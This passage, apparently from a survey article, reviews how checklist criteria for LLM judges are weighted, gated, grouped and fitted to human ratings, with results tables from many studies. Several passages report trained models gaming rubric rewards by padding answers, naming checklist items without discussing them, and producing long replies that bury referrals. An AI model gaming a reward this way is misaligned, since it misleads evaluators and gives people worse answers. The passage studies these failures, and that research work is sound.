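The value of *α* depends on how widely the known grades for that prompt are spread. If every rated response got a 9, the trees have no differences in grade to learn from and *α* is 0. If the grades are spread evenly from 1 to 10, *α* is 1. If half the responses got an 8 and half a 9, *α* is log 2 / log 10 = 0.30, so the equal-weight score still gets most of the weight.

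The table compares the versions for seven of the thirteen judges. The first three columns of results are the percentage of human choices on MT-Bench that the scores matched. The last two are Spearman correlations between the judge's ranking of 12 models on WildBench and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Single: equal | Trees alone | Blend | Ranking: equal | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
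| Mistral-Nemo | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.2% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.8% | 59.9% | 62.9% | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2-7B | 58.6% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 0.895 | 0.930 |
| Phi-3-mini | 61.2% | 57.4% | 60.9% | 0.916 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.2% | 52.7% | 55.6% | 0.622 | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 54.3% | 47.2% | 50.9% | 0.811 | 0.895 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.6% | 42.0% | 41.9% | −0.357 | 0.846 |

On single responses, the blend helped five of the thirteen judges and hurt the other eight. Llama-3.2-1B gained 8.3 points, but the rest lost half a point on average. The trees alone did worse than equal weights for twelve judges, by 4 points on average, so blending mostly limited the losses from a poor fit.

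The model rankings look much better. The blend improved them for eight judges and left the other five unchanged, and the trees alone did at least as well as the blend for every judge. Averaging over about a thousand prompts probably cancels most of the random error from fitting but keeps the correction of a judge's consistent mistakes. Llama-3.2-1B is an extreme case, because its equal-weight scores ranked the models partly backwards. A fit can still use such a judge by counting its "yes" answers against a response.

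These results may be evidence about imitating GPT-4o more than about fitting to human ratings. On Arena-Hard, Wei and colleagues fitted the trees to GPT-4o's grades of ten models' responses. If they used similar labels for the other benchmarks, they used human judgements only to test the scores. Ten responses per prompt would also mean only one or two responses per question on a checklist of five to ten questions.

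One example of the learned weights concerns a thin-walled cylinder under pressure. The user asks for two stresses, the volumetric strain and the change in volume. With equal weights, each question would count for 0.143:

| What the question checks | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Radial stress of −5 MPa | 0.296 |
| Tangential stress of 375 MPa | 0.272 |
| Inner radius of 150 mm | 0.069 |
| Method for the tangential strain | 0.146 |
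| Poisson's ratio and modulus of elasticity | 0.064 |
| Calculation of the initial volume | 0.094 |
| Volumetric strain and change in volume | 0.059 |

Wei and colleagues interpret these weights as importance, and point out that finding the inner radius is easy and matters less than the stresses. But the lowest weight went to the volumetric strain and the change in volume, which are half of what the user asked for. A fitted weight reflects how much a verdict helps to predict the grade, so an important criterion can get a low weight if almost every response fails it or the small judge can't check it.

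### The same criteria for thousands of comparisons

*EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had far more data for each weight because it used the same criteria for many prompts. The benchmark has 3,861 prompts from 69 tasks, such as writing product descriptions and answering customers. It has one pool of 37 abilities instead of a checklist for each prompt. The abilities include keeping to a length limit, showing empathy and using only facts from the input. Each task uses the abilities that apply, about 15 on average.

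The inputs are scores from 0 to 10 for each ability, usually averaged over three judges, rather than verdicts on single yes/no items. The target is the preferences of people who work in retail. The main analysis uses 18,780 pairs of responses on which all annotators agreed.

Fitting adjusts the weights to put the preferred response ahead by at least 1. A lead of 1 or more has no penalty, and any shortfall is penalised by its square, so a lead of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.6² = 0.36. If the preferred response trails by 0.5, the penalty is 1.5² = 2.25. The weights can't be negative, so a higher ability score can never lower the total score.

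Liang and colleagues fitted one global set of weights, then a set for each of 13 categories, then a set for each task. A penalty can pull the weights for a category towards the global ones, and those for a task towards the ones for its category. The table shows agreement with people on prompts that the fit didn't use. The last column adds pairs on which only a majority of annotators agreed, although the weights still come from the unanimous pairs:

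| Scoring method | Unanimous pairs | All majority pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 78.5% | 69.2% |
| Equal weights | 82.5% | 72.7% |
| Global fitted weights | 85.2% | 75.1% |
| Category weights | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Task weights | 89.0% | 77.3% |

The task weights scored 6.4 points higher than equal weights on the unanimous pairs, a larger gain than most of the weights in the previous section achieved without human ratings. On all the majority pairs, the gain was 4.6 points. Nearly half of the majority pairs are unanimous, so the gain on the pairs where people disagreed must be only about 3 points.

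Some of the improvement may come from breaking ties, which count as errors here. Ties probably affect direct ratings most, because these are averages of three whole numbers. With one judge instead of three, direct ratings agreed with people only 65% to 72% of the time. But fitting also helped each judge used alone, where task weights beat equal weights by 6 to 9 points.

The task weights also had an advantage they wouldn't always have in practice. The test held out prompts but apparently not models, so the same models could have written both the responses used for fitting and those used for testing. If people usually prefer one model's writing in a task, the weights may favour the abilities that model is strongest in. The weights might work less well for a new model with different strengths.

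A harder test left out all the preferences from one task at a time, for 68 of the tasks. Equal weights agreed with people on 82.6% of the pairs, global weights on 84.6% and category weights on 84.8%. The global weights' advantage over equal weights is well beyond chance (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.0 points), but the category weights' further 0.2-point gain is not. About a third of the 6.4-point gain carried over to tasks whose preferences had been left out.

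More complicated predictors didn't help. When Liang and colleagues gave the same ability scores to other methods, a linear regression reached 86.2% and a neural network 86.9%. Ensembles of trees were in the same range, while a single decision tree reached only 81.2%. A weighted sum therefore gave most of the gain, and the shared task weights added two or three points.

### A separate set of weights for each rater

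The neural network in that comparison comes from *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method first presented in 2024. *LLM-Rubric* fits the scores to each rater separately, because one rater may care most about citations and another about brevity, and some raters give higher marks than others. The network has a set of parameters shared by all raters, plus adjustments to them for each rater.

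In their study, GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about conversations with a technical support assistant, including one on overall satisfaction. The network received the probability of each possible answer, usually on a scale from 1 to 4. It learned from 741 ratings that 24 people gave to artificial conversations. Hashemi and colleagues then tested it on 223 real conversations, each rated by the person who had taken part in it:

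| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Direct rating, adjusted for each rater | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, no personal adjustments | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions, with personal adjustments | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The direct rating was less accurate than predicting the same average satisfaction for every conversation, which needs no judge and would have a typical error of 0.82. The nine questions helped considerably, but they reached a correlation of 0.35 only when combined with the personal adjustments, and that is still low.

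The small errors and the low correlations are hard to reconcile. On the artificial conversations, the typical error was 0.396, again compared with 0.82 for a constant guess. If both measures covered all the ratings together, an error that small would require a correlation of at least 0.87, but the reported correlation is 0.40. One possible explanation is that the correlations were calculated separately for each rater. Much of the reduction in error could then come from learning how generous each rater is, which doesn't help predict which of two responses that rater will prefer.

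The quality of the answers mattered more than the method of combining them, because weights can't add information that the judge's answers lack. When the network also received the rater's own answers to the other eight questions, the correlation on real conversations rose from 0.35 to 0.72.

In the e-commerce comparison, LLM-Rubric agreed with people on 86.3% of pairs, a rate between those of the global and category weights. Liang and colleagues had a newer model write nine questions for each task. Their data didn't identify the annotators, so they made LLM-Rubric's personal adjustments for each task instead of each person. The comparison therefore tested the network and its questions, but not how well the method adapts to individual raters.

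### How many ratings does each weight need?

The e-commerce study also measured what happens when ratings are scarce. Liang and colleagues kept only some of the prompts used for fitting and tested the resulting weights as before. In the "task alone" column, each task's weights come only from its own pairs. The "task, shared" column uses the penalties that pull them towards the category and global weights:

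| Pairs per task | Task alone | Task, shared | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 78.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| 21 | 80.4% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 52 | 84.0% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
| 105 | 86.0% | 87.3% | 85.1% |

Equal weights reach 82.5% without any ratings. Weights fitted to each task separately scored 4 points lower when each task had 11 pairs for about 15 weights. They overtook equal weights somewhere between 21 and 52 pairs per task, or roughly 1.5 to 3.5 pairs per weight. The global weights did better from the start because they were fitted to all the tasks together, and 11 pairs from each of 69 tasks gave about 760 pairs for 37 weights.

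This is far less data per weight than Dawes recommends, and less than CheckEval's unsuccessful regressions had. But unanimous preferences are less noisy than individual ratings, and a rule against negative weights prevents some of the worst errors.

Other studies also found that fitting to a small sample can reduce agreement with human ratings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) rescaled a judge's scores on each quality to match human ratings, which requires fitting only two numbers per quality. Rescaling lowered the correlation with human ratings when it was based on fewer than about 40 to 80 rated items, and it never helped with one of the models tested.

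In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic models with 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, to the labels of 17 datasets. Averaged over 21 judges, agreement with labels not used for fitting rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The 66.5% is for the judges' own overall choices, so the study doesn't show how much better the fitted weights are than equal ones. In a test with four judges, fitting to 32 labels per dataset raised agreement for two and slightly lowered it for the other two, while 256 labels raised it for all four, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Most of the benefit came from the six attributes with the largest weights. Using only those six lowered agreement by 0.6 to 1.4 points compared with using all 87, but choosing them required the full training data.

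Few evaluators will have dozens of human ratings for every prompt, so fitting a separate weight for each item on a tailored checklist is rarely practical. They could instead label each item by type, such as accuracy, format or tone, and fit one weight per type across all prompts. The results on unseen tasks suggest this could work, but those tasks used graded abilities with fixed definitions, and yes/no items of the same type may differ much more in importance.

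### Learning a taste for length or style

Even with plenty of data, fitted weights reproduce whatever the annotators tend to reward. If the annotators like long answers, fitting will raise the weight of any criterion that long answers meet more often, whether or not anyone cares about that criterion. Testing on new comparisons from the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because those comparisons reflect the same preference.

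Cao and colleagues found that the preferred responses were usually the wordier ones in Nectar, a dataset labelled by an AI model, but the less wordy ones in a benchmark called PPE Best-of-K. Weights fitted to one of these datasets could therefore make scores worse on the other.

Fitted weights can also exploit how a dataset was built. In the RM-Bench pairs, differences in style made the labels so easy to predict that fitting brought several judges close to perfect agreement. The average gain was 5.5 points over all 17 datasets but only 4.0 without RM-Bench, which implies a gain of nearly 30 points on RM-Bench alone. An evaluator could easily mistake this gain for a much better understanding of quality.

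One precaution is to include the difference in length as an extra input when fitting the weights and leave it out when scoring. The weight on length can then account for a general preference for long answers, which might otherwise affect the weights on the criteria. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) studies LLM judges with a related model, in which a judge's score is a multiple of the human preference plus a contribution from features such as length. The effects of length and quality are difficult to separate when longer answers are also better, and a few hundred comparisons may not be enough.

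The weights can be unstable even when the scores predict preferences well. Liang and colleagues resampled the prompts 300 times and refitted the weights each time. For food delivery recommendations, formatting abilities had the largest share of the weight in 98% of the samples. For user reviews, style had the largest share in only 51%, and the confidence interval for its share ran from 0 to 73%. If several abilities tend to rise and fall together, quite different weights can give nearly the same scores, so one set of weights isn't a reliable list of what people value.

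Fitted weights can also become outdated. Hashemi and colleagues warn that once developers aim for a high score, texts may increasingly be written to suit the scoring system. The weights reflect which criteria went with human approval in older responses, and a model trained on the score may learn to meet those criteria without writing responses that people approve of. People would then have to rate some of the new responses before anyone could trust the old weights.

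## What if failing one essential criterion should outweigh the rest?

A weighted sum can guarantee that failing an essential criterion outweighs passing all the others only if that criterion weighs more than the others combined, and only one criterion per checklist can. Stricter rules withhold credit when something essential is missing. In training, several of these rules have produced better models than a plain sum, but one of the strictest did worse. Only one of the studies below had people compare the resulting responses.

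### How heavy would the criterion have to be?

Because of compensation, response B in the rice example gets half the marks even though its answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a larger weight, a response with a wrong answer loses more points, but it can still earn points on the minor criteria.

Let *w* be the weight of the essential criterion and *S* the sum of all the other weights. A response that meets only the essential criterion scores *w*/(*w* + *S*), and one that meets everything else scores *S*/(*w* + *S*). No combination of other criteria can offset the failure only if:

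*w* > *S*

In the rice example, *S* is 5, so a response with the correct answer and nothing else would only tie with B at the essential criterion's current weight of 5. With a weight of 6, it would win by 0.55 to 0.45. On a 30-item checklist where every other criterion has a weight of 1, the essential one would need a weight above 29 to outweigh the rest.

Published weights are usually much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues have a model write the criteria, and they define an essential criterion as a fact or safety check whose "omission invalidates the response". But they weight essential criteria at 1.0 and optional ones at 0.3, so meeting four optional criteria outweighs failing an essential one.

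A weight above *S* ensures only that the answers are ranked correctly. With a weight of 6, B still scores 0.45, which matters when averaging scores over many prompts. Keeping B below 0.10 would require a weight above 45, and the minor criteria would then make up less than a tenth of the score and barely distinguish good answers from each other.

With two essential criteria, no weights can make each failure outweigh everything else. Each essential criterion would need a weight larger than all the other weights combined, so each of the two weights would have to be larger than the other, which is impossible. Suppose a checklist has four essential criteria with a weight of 6 each and minor ones worth 5 in total. A response that fails one essential criterion and meets everything else scores 23/29 = 0.79, which looks like a good result.

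### Rules that withhold credit

The strictest alternative gives credit only to a response that meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (2025), a benchmark of instruction following, reports the share of responses that do. The score is the product of the verdicts, so a single 0 makes it 0:

score = *v*₁ × *v*₂ × … × *v*ₙ

A *gate* applies this rule only to the essential criteria and leaves the rest to the usual sum:

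score = (product of the verdicts on essential criteria) × (weighted or unweighted score)

Suppose giving the correct answer is the only essential criterion. B meets the other four criteria but fails this one, so its unweighted score of 0.80 is multiplied by 0 and becomes 0. A keeps its score of 0.40 and ranks higher. This method doesn't require choosing a weight for the correct answer, but someone still has to decide which criteria are essential.

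A large enough penalty has the same effect if the evaluator raises negative scores to 0. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on banking tasks, does this with a penalty of 1 for each failed mandatory criterion. The weighted score can't exceed 1 before the penalty, so a single failure always reduces it to 0. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, a confirmed serious fault cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria.

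*Grouping* is less severe. The evaluator divides the checklist into groups, and each group earns its total weight only if the response meets all of its criteria:

score = (*W*₁*G*₁ + *W*₂*G*₂ + …) / (*W*₁ + *W*₂ + …)

*W* is a group's total weight, and *G* is the product of the verdicts in it. If the correct answer and the source form one group and the three minor criteria form another, A scores 7/10 and B scores 3/10. But groups need careful design, because a response with the correct answer but no source would lose all 7 points, and would tie with B if it met the minor criteria.

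A *dependency graph* records which criteria make sense only if the response also meets another one. A source, for example, is worth little when it supports a wrong answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, propose a method called GEAR that reduces the credit for such a criterion according to this formula:

adjusted verdict = verdict × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *λ*)

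Here *q* is the adjusted verdict on the prerequisite, and *λ* is the share of the credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. GEAR uses three values of *λ*:

- 0.6 for a weak link. Advice about warm compresses makes more sense if the response has identified a muscle strain, but can be useful anyway.
- 0.2 for a strong link. A response should first explain that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal before it gets much credit for ruling out low potassium as the cause.
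- 0 for a condition that makes another criterion relevant. A penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy counts only if the patient is pregnant.

With a strong link from the correct answer to the source, B keeps only 0.4 of its 2 points for the source and scores 3.4/10. If the judge thought B's answer had a 50% chance of being right, B would keep 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% of those 2 points.

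The table shows how these rules score the two responses:

| Rule | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Weights of 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Same weights, with a gate on the correct answer | 0.70 | 0 |
| Same weights, two groups | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Same weights, source depends on correct answer | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| All criteria must pass | 0 | 0 |

Only the gate and the pass-all rule completely prevent other criteria from compensating for the wrong answer. With groups, B still earns points from the other group, and with the graph, it still earns points from the criteria that don't depend on the answer.

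### What strict rules cost

The pass-all rule produces many ties. If each response has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, only 11% of responses meet all ten (0.8¹⁰), so about 81% of pairs tie. Even if the rule ordered every other pair correctly, its pairwise accuracy would be only about 60%, counting each tie as half correct. A gate on one criterion that 80% of responses meet causes far fewer ties, because both responses fail it in only 4% of pairs.

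Ties are also a problem in training, where a model typically learns from the differences between several attempts at the same prompt. One version of the experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged the whole medical checklist into a single pass-or-fail item. Between 63% and 66% of the groups of eight attempts then received identical rewards, so the model could learn nothing from them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses checklists of 10 to 40 criteria and rewards the share that a response meets, partly because this gives credit for progress. But a single number of either kind doesn't show which part of a response earned the reward, a problem that *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) tries to solve.

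Strict rules also discard information about how many criteria a response met. In an example from *AdvancedIF*, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks with bold, italic and underlined headings. The response lists eight hikes in the right order with correctly formatted times, but its headings are only bold. It meets six of seven criteria, yet the pass-all rule gives it 0, the same score as an empty response.

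Rounding a judge's confidence to a yes or no loses some detail. Fan and colleagues found that Mistral-7B's log-probability scores put 75.3% of PointRubric's response groups in exactly the right order, compared with 31.4% for its yes/no verdicts. Ties counted as errors, which explains some of the gap.

Finally, one wrong verdict can decide the whole score. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that was right on 95.0% of criteria but on only 87.3% of whole responses, even though responses had just three criteria on average. If errors were independent, a judge with the same accuracy would get every verdict right on a 20-criterion checklist for only 36% of responses. Under a pass-all rule, nearly two thirds of flawless responses would score 0, whereas under an unweighted sum each mistake would lower their score by 0.05.

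This risk affects a gate only through its essential criteria, so it makes sense to check those most carefully. *Bank-World* uses programs to check whether an agent took the required actions. If a program reports a failure, the criterion fails regardless of the judge's verdict.

### Does a stricter training reward help?

*AdvancedIF* tested the pass-all rule as a reward. The researchers trained Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards and measured how often its responses met every criterion, according to OpenAI's o3-mini:

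| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All or nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 |

The all-or-nothing reward had the best average, but it was 8 points behind the share of criteria met on instructions from earlier turns. (The published average for the mixed reward is 55.7, which doesn't match its three results. Their mean is 52.8, so mixing the rewards may have been the worst option instead of a compromise.)

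The test used the pass-all rule, which favours a model trained on that rule. The study didn't measure whether people preferred the responses, and someone who wants a list of hikes may not mind headings that are only bold.

Yu and colleagues used a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. Their judge can also give half credit, so they set the reward to 0 if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Otherwise the reward is the weighted sum. They tested this on three sets of training data. Compared with a reward based on the final answer alone, it raised average accuracy on 15 benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. Before this training, the model scored 73.5.

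This is only weak evidence for the gate, because Yu and colleagues also added a checklist, used programs to verify some criteria, and rescaled the judge's scores. They didn't test the same system without the gate. They used fixed rules and GPT-4o-mini to compare the answers with known correct ones, so the results don't measure human preference either.

The rescaling can also make the gate harsher than it looks, because it spreads out the scores that attempts at the same prompt receive on each criterion. If all attempts score between 0.90 and 1.00 on two essential criteria, an attempt with the lowest score on both can end up with 0.5 on each. The gate then treats these scores as two partial failures and gives the attempt no credit.

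### The same criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* isolates the effect of the combination rule better because it kept the wording of the training criteria fixed. As described earlier, training with a weighted sum raised a medical model's HealthBench coverage but halved its appropriateness on separate criteria from physicians. The researchers also tested a rule that gave credit for a group of criteria only if the response met all of them. A language model sorted the 20 to 30 criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes or deciding where the patient should go.

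Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a single description. It adds a *failure clause*, which names something that makes the group fail whatever else the response contains, such as delaying urgent care. These are averages over three training runs:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 |
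| Groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric, partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric, one group for everything | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and ProRubric recovered slightly more. Both also improved coverage. All three runs with grouped criteria did better on appropriateness than all three runs that used the sum, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

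Tripling the weight of the critical criteria didn't help, even though the researchers also gave duplicates and formatting items no weight and penalised needless tests. But the critical weights were far too small to prevent compensation. About 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have had about 38% of the positive weight after tripling, shared among three or four of them on a typical checklist. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate increase isn't enough, but it didn't test a weight above *S*.

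Partial credit worked about as well as pass or fail, so strictness can't be the main reason for the improvement. The researchers think it helps that meeting one criterion alone earns no points. If a model meets each of the other three criteria in a group half the time, learning to meet the fourth raises its score by only an eighth of the group's weight on average (0.5³). A response that otherwise fails a group gains nothing by mentioning one more item.

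They also tested this on edited answers before any training. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points under the sum, but lowered it by 0.3 points when the same criteria were in groups. Deleting the most important advice lowered the score by 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 with groups, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping therefore seems to work mainly by removing the reward for padding, and it didn't make the missing advice decisive, as a gate would.

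When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that a referral not be buried in a long text. The model trained with ProRubric used 5,300 characters and met both. But its medical answers were on average more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because covering another group still earned points.

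DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged coverage and appropriateness. On a separate set of medical responses, it agreed with physicians' verdicts nearly as well as the physicians agreed with each other (0.62 compared with 0.65), though it did worse on complex responses. No clinicians or patients judged the trained models, so human preference remains unmeasured. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared whole answers without a checklist, and both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum. They disagreed about ProRubric. Among the pairs where each had a clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in 33% and GPT-5.6-luna in 80%.

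Groups don't suit every task. ProRubric did slightly worse than the sum on ResearchQA (61.1 versus 62.9), where the goal is to cover many points. In creative and practical writing, even the sum improved appropriateness.

### Reducing credit instead of removing it

Lv and colleagues trained two models with three combination rules and the same criteria, weights and training judge. Their "hard" version uses GEAR's dependency graph but removes all credit for a criterion when a prerequisite fails. The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with Qwen3-32B as the final judge:

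| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard dependency gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

GEAR scored 6 to 7 points higher than the sum, while the hard gates scored more than 2 points lower. Lv and colleagues found the same order when they used each benchmark's own grading method. When they randomly rearranged the links in the graph, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.6, slightly below its result with the sum, so reducing credit helps only when the links make sense.

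The poor result for hard gates doesn't rule out a gate on one clearly essential criterion. The medical checklists averaged about 11 criteria and 11 links, so a wrong verdict could remove credit in many places. A small language model chose the links, and when people checked 180 of them, about one in twelve wasn't a real dependency. On 300 cases labelled by people, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that should have counted, compared with 65% for GEAR.

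The yes/no decisions seem to cause much of the drop in score. When Lv and colleagues kept the probabilities but cut *λ* to 0.13 for weak links and almost 0 for strong ones, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 68.0, higher than with the sum. The hard version, which treated each prerequisite as either met or failed, scored 64.0 with only slightly lower values of *λ*. If a judge is 55% sure that a prerequisite is met, using the probability keeps more than half of the credit, whereas with a yes/no decision a small drop in the judge's confidence can remove all of it.

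A simpler option is to write the condition into the criterion. For example, "Cites a source" could become "Gives the correct answer and cites a source for it". With criteria rewritten this way and still combined by an ordinary sum, Qwen2.5-7B scored 69.9, a gain more than half as large as GEAR's.

Lv and colleagues also had people compare 250 pairs of responses without knowing which model had written them. The raters preferred the GEAR-trained model's response to the sum-trained model's in 72.9% of the comparisons that weren't tied (95% confidence interval 66.7% to 78.3%). This is the only human comparison in these training studies, and it measured how well the responses seemed to fit the checklist, not whether experts considered them correct.

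It also compares trained models, so it can't show whether GEAR's scores for finished responses agree with people better than a sum does. None of these studies tested whether scores from gates or groups do either. The closest evidence is the essay study discussed earlier, where combined scores, including those from a strict rule, didn't consistently agree with human raters better than one overall judgement did. An evaluator who already has human preferences can test a gate with little extra work, because it uses the same verdicts as the sum and changes only the arithmetic.

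## How much depends on the criteria and the judge rather than the weights?

The criteria can matter far more than their weights. On RubricBench, replacing human-written criteria with model-written ones lowered pairwise accuracy by about 25 points, while none of the weights discussed above raised it by more than three. Replacing one strong judge with another usually changes the results less than replacing the checklist does. But every judge makes mistakes, and a mistake on a heavily weighted criterion distorts the score more.

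### Criteria from people and from models

Pan and colleagues, who developed URW, scored the same response pairs with two kinds of checklist. People had written or checked one kind, and a model had generated the other. The table shows pairwise accuracy, with half credit for ties:

| Benchmark and judge | Human criteria, equal weights | Generated criteria, equal weights | Generated criteria, URW |
|---|---|---|---|
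| RubricBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.0% | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| RubricBench, Qwen 3.8 Max | 79.1% | 53.8% | 55.1% |
| RubricBench, GLM 5.3 | 80.3% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| ResearchQA, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.3% | 55.3% | 56.2% |
| ResearchQA, Qwen 3.8 Max | 60.9% | 58.3% | 62.4% |
| ResearchQA, GLM 5.3 | 63.0% | 58.0% | 61.5% |

On RubricBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro did no better than chance with the generated criteria, and URW recovered only 1.1 to 1.4 points. The loss on ResearchQA was much smaller, between 2.6 and 8.0 points. With Qwen 3.8 Max, the generated criteria with URW even beat the human criteria with equal weights, though only by two or three of the 169 pairs.

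*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes only difficult pairs, which have complex instructions, flawed reasoning or a worse response that looks better, for example because it is at least 1.5 times as long. A checklist that rewards thoroughness will often favour the wrong response in such pairs, so the loss on ordinary pairs is probably smaller.

Seven judges also went through the criteria and then picked the better response themselves. They were right on 47% to 60% of pairs with their own criteria and on 73% to 85% with the human criteria, and each judge gained between 22 and 28 percentage points. With the human criteria, six of the seven were within three points of one another, and GPT-4o-mini was about nine points behind the lowest of them.

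Five methods of generating checklists recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human criterion. Unmatched items aren't necessarily bad, since Qian and colleagues found in a similar comparison that 9% to 27% of generated criteria were valid and relevant even though the experts had left them out. But generating more doesn't fill the gaps, and an eightfold increase in sampling lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% with its own full checklists.

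### Weights can't restore a missing criterion

Suppose the checklist for Dana's email had no question about the deadline. Her email meets the other four criteria, so it would score 1.0 whatever their weights. A second draft that also asks for a repair by Friday would get the same score.

A missing criterion can also make the worse response win. One RubricBench user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" and gave no interest rate. People preferred a response that asked for the rate to one that assumed 3% and calculated an answer. The human checklist has criteria for noticing the missing rate, not guessing it, and asking for it. The generated checklist covers only the calculation, so the response that assumed 3% would win with any positive weights. Only a negative weight could reverse the order, which would deduct points for correct arithmetic.

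Weights can remove criteria that don't belong, so they may help a little with a padded checklist, but they can't add missing criteria. Human checklists have gaps too. In a RubricBench pair about hydration, both responses met every human criterion, and the judge preferred one for a reason that wasn't on the checklist.

Generated checklists often give two responses nearly the same score. *Rubricon* (2026), which presents a method for generating and refining checklists, compares six methods on RubricBench and leaves out comparisons where the scores differ by 0.10 or less. This excludes 38% to 54% of the comparisons, depending on the method. Weights could most easily change which response scores higher in these close comparisons, if the checklist contained the right criteria.

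The method also affects how much each criterion counts. In *Rubricon*'s comparison on ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks, the expert checklists average 30.5 criteria and the generated ones average between 11.8 and 41.9. With equal weights, a criterion on the shortest lists therefore counts about 3.5 times as much as one on the longest.

### Choosing criteria by trying them out

One way to improve a generated checklist is to test its criteria on sample responses before using them. Qian and colleagues did this for 750 RubricBench prompts. Three models wrote six responses to each prompt, two meant to be strong, two medium and two weak. Two judges then graded every response on each candidate criterion, on a five-point scale. Candidate sets of criteria competed on this score:

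usefulness = discrimination − judge variance − 0.10 × redundancy − 0.02 × (number of criteria − 1)

Discrimination is how much a criterion's grades vary across the six responses, and judge variance is how much the two judges' grades differ on the same response. Redundancy is the share of criterion pairs whose grades have a correlation above 0.90. Qian and colleagues then measured how the chosen criteria behaved on the actual RubricBench pairs:

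| How they obtained the criteria | Discrimination | Judge variance | Invalid criteria | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request to a model | 0.511 | 0.275 | not measured | 48.1% |
| Request for valid, discriminating, stable criteria | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| Selection on sample responses | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.84% | 49.0% |
| Selection after a semantic filter | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

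The semantic filter rejects criteria that are unclear or don't fit the task. Without it, selection gave the best discrimination and the lowest judge variance, but 17.84% of the chosen revisions were invalid. A criterion can separate responses and get consistent verdicts even if it is irrelevant to the request. For Dana's email, "Does it give a phone number?" might do both, although she never asked for one. Furuhashi and colleagues found that even criteria that look reasonable can make a judge's grades worse.

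Selection and the filter together raised accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 14 of 750 pairs, which left it at only around 50%. The new criteria separated responses better, but apparently not by the qualities that people cared about.

The filter made more difference inside the full ARTS-Hybrid method. Removing it lowered accuracy by 14.0 points on RM-Bench's chat pairs, 8.6 on RewardBench 2's focus set, 2.6 on JudgeBench and 1.5 on precise instructions. The chat set is small, so 14 points may be only about 18 pairs. Removing the selection on sample responses lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on the chat pairs and changed the other three results by less than 1.5 points. In the same study, changing only the combination rule moved accuracy by at most 1.7 points.

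### Checks that correct answers fail

Criteria can also be so demanding that good responses fail them. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) built 12 artificial cloud-computing environments with known security weaknesses. They had Claude models grade 24 correct reports on these weaknesses and 48 reports with a deliberate flaw. A report passed only if it met every check.

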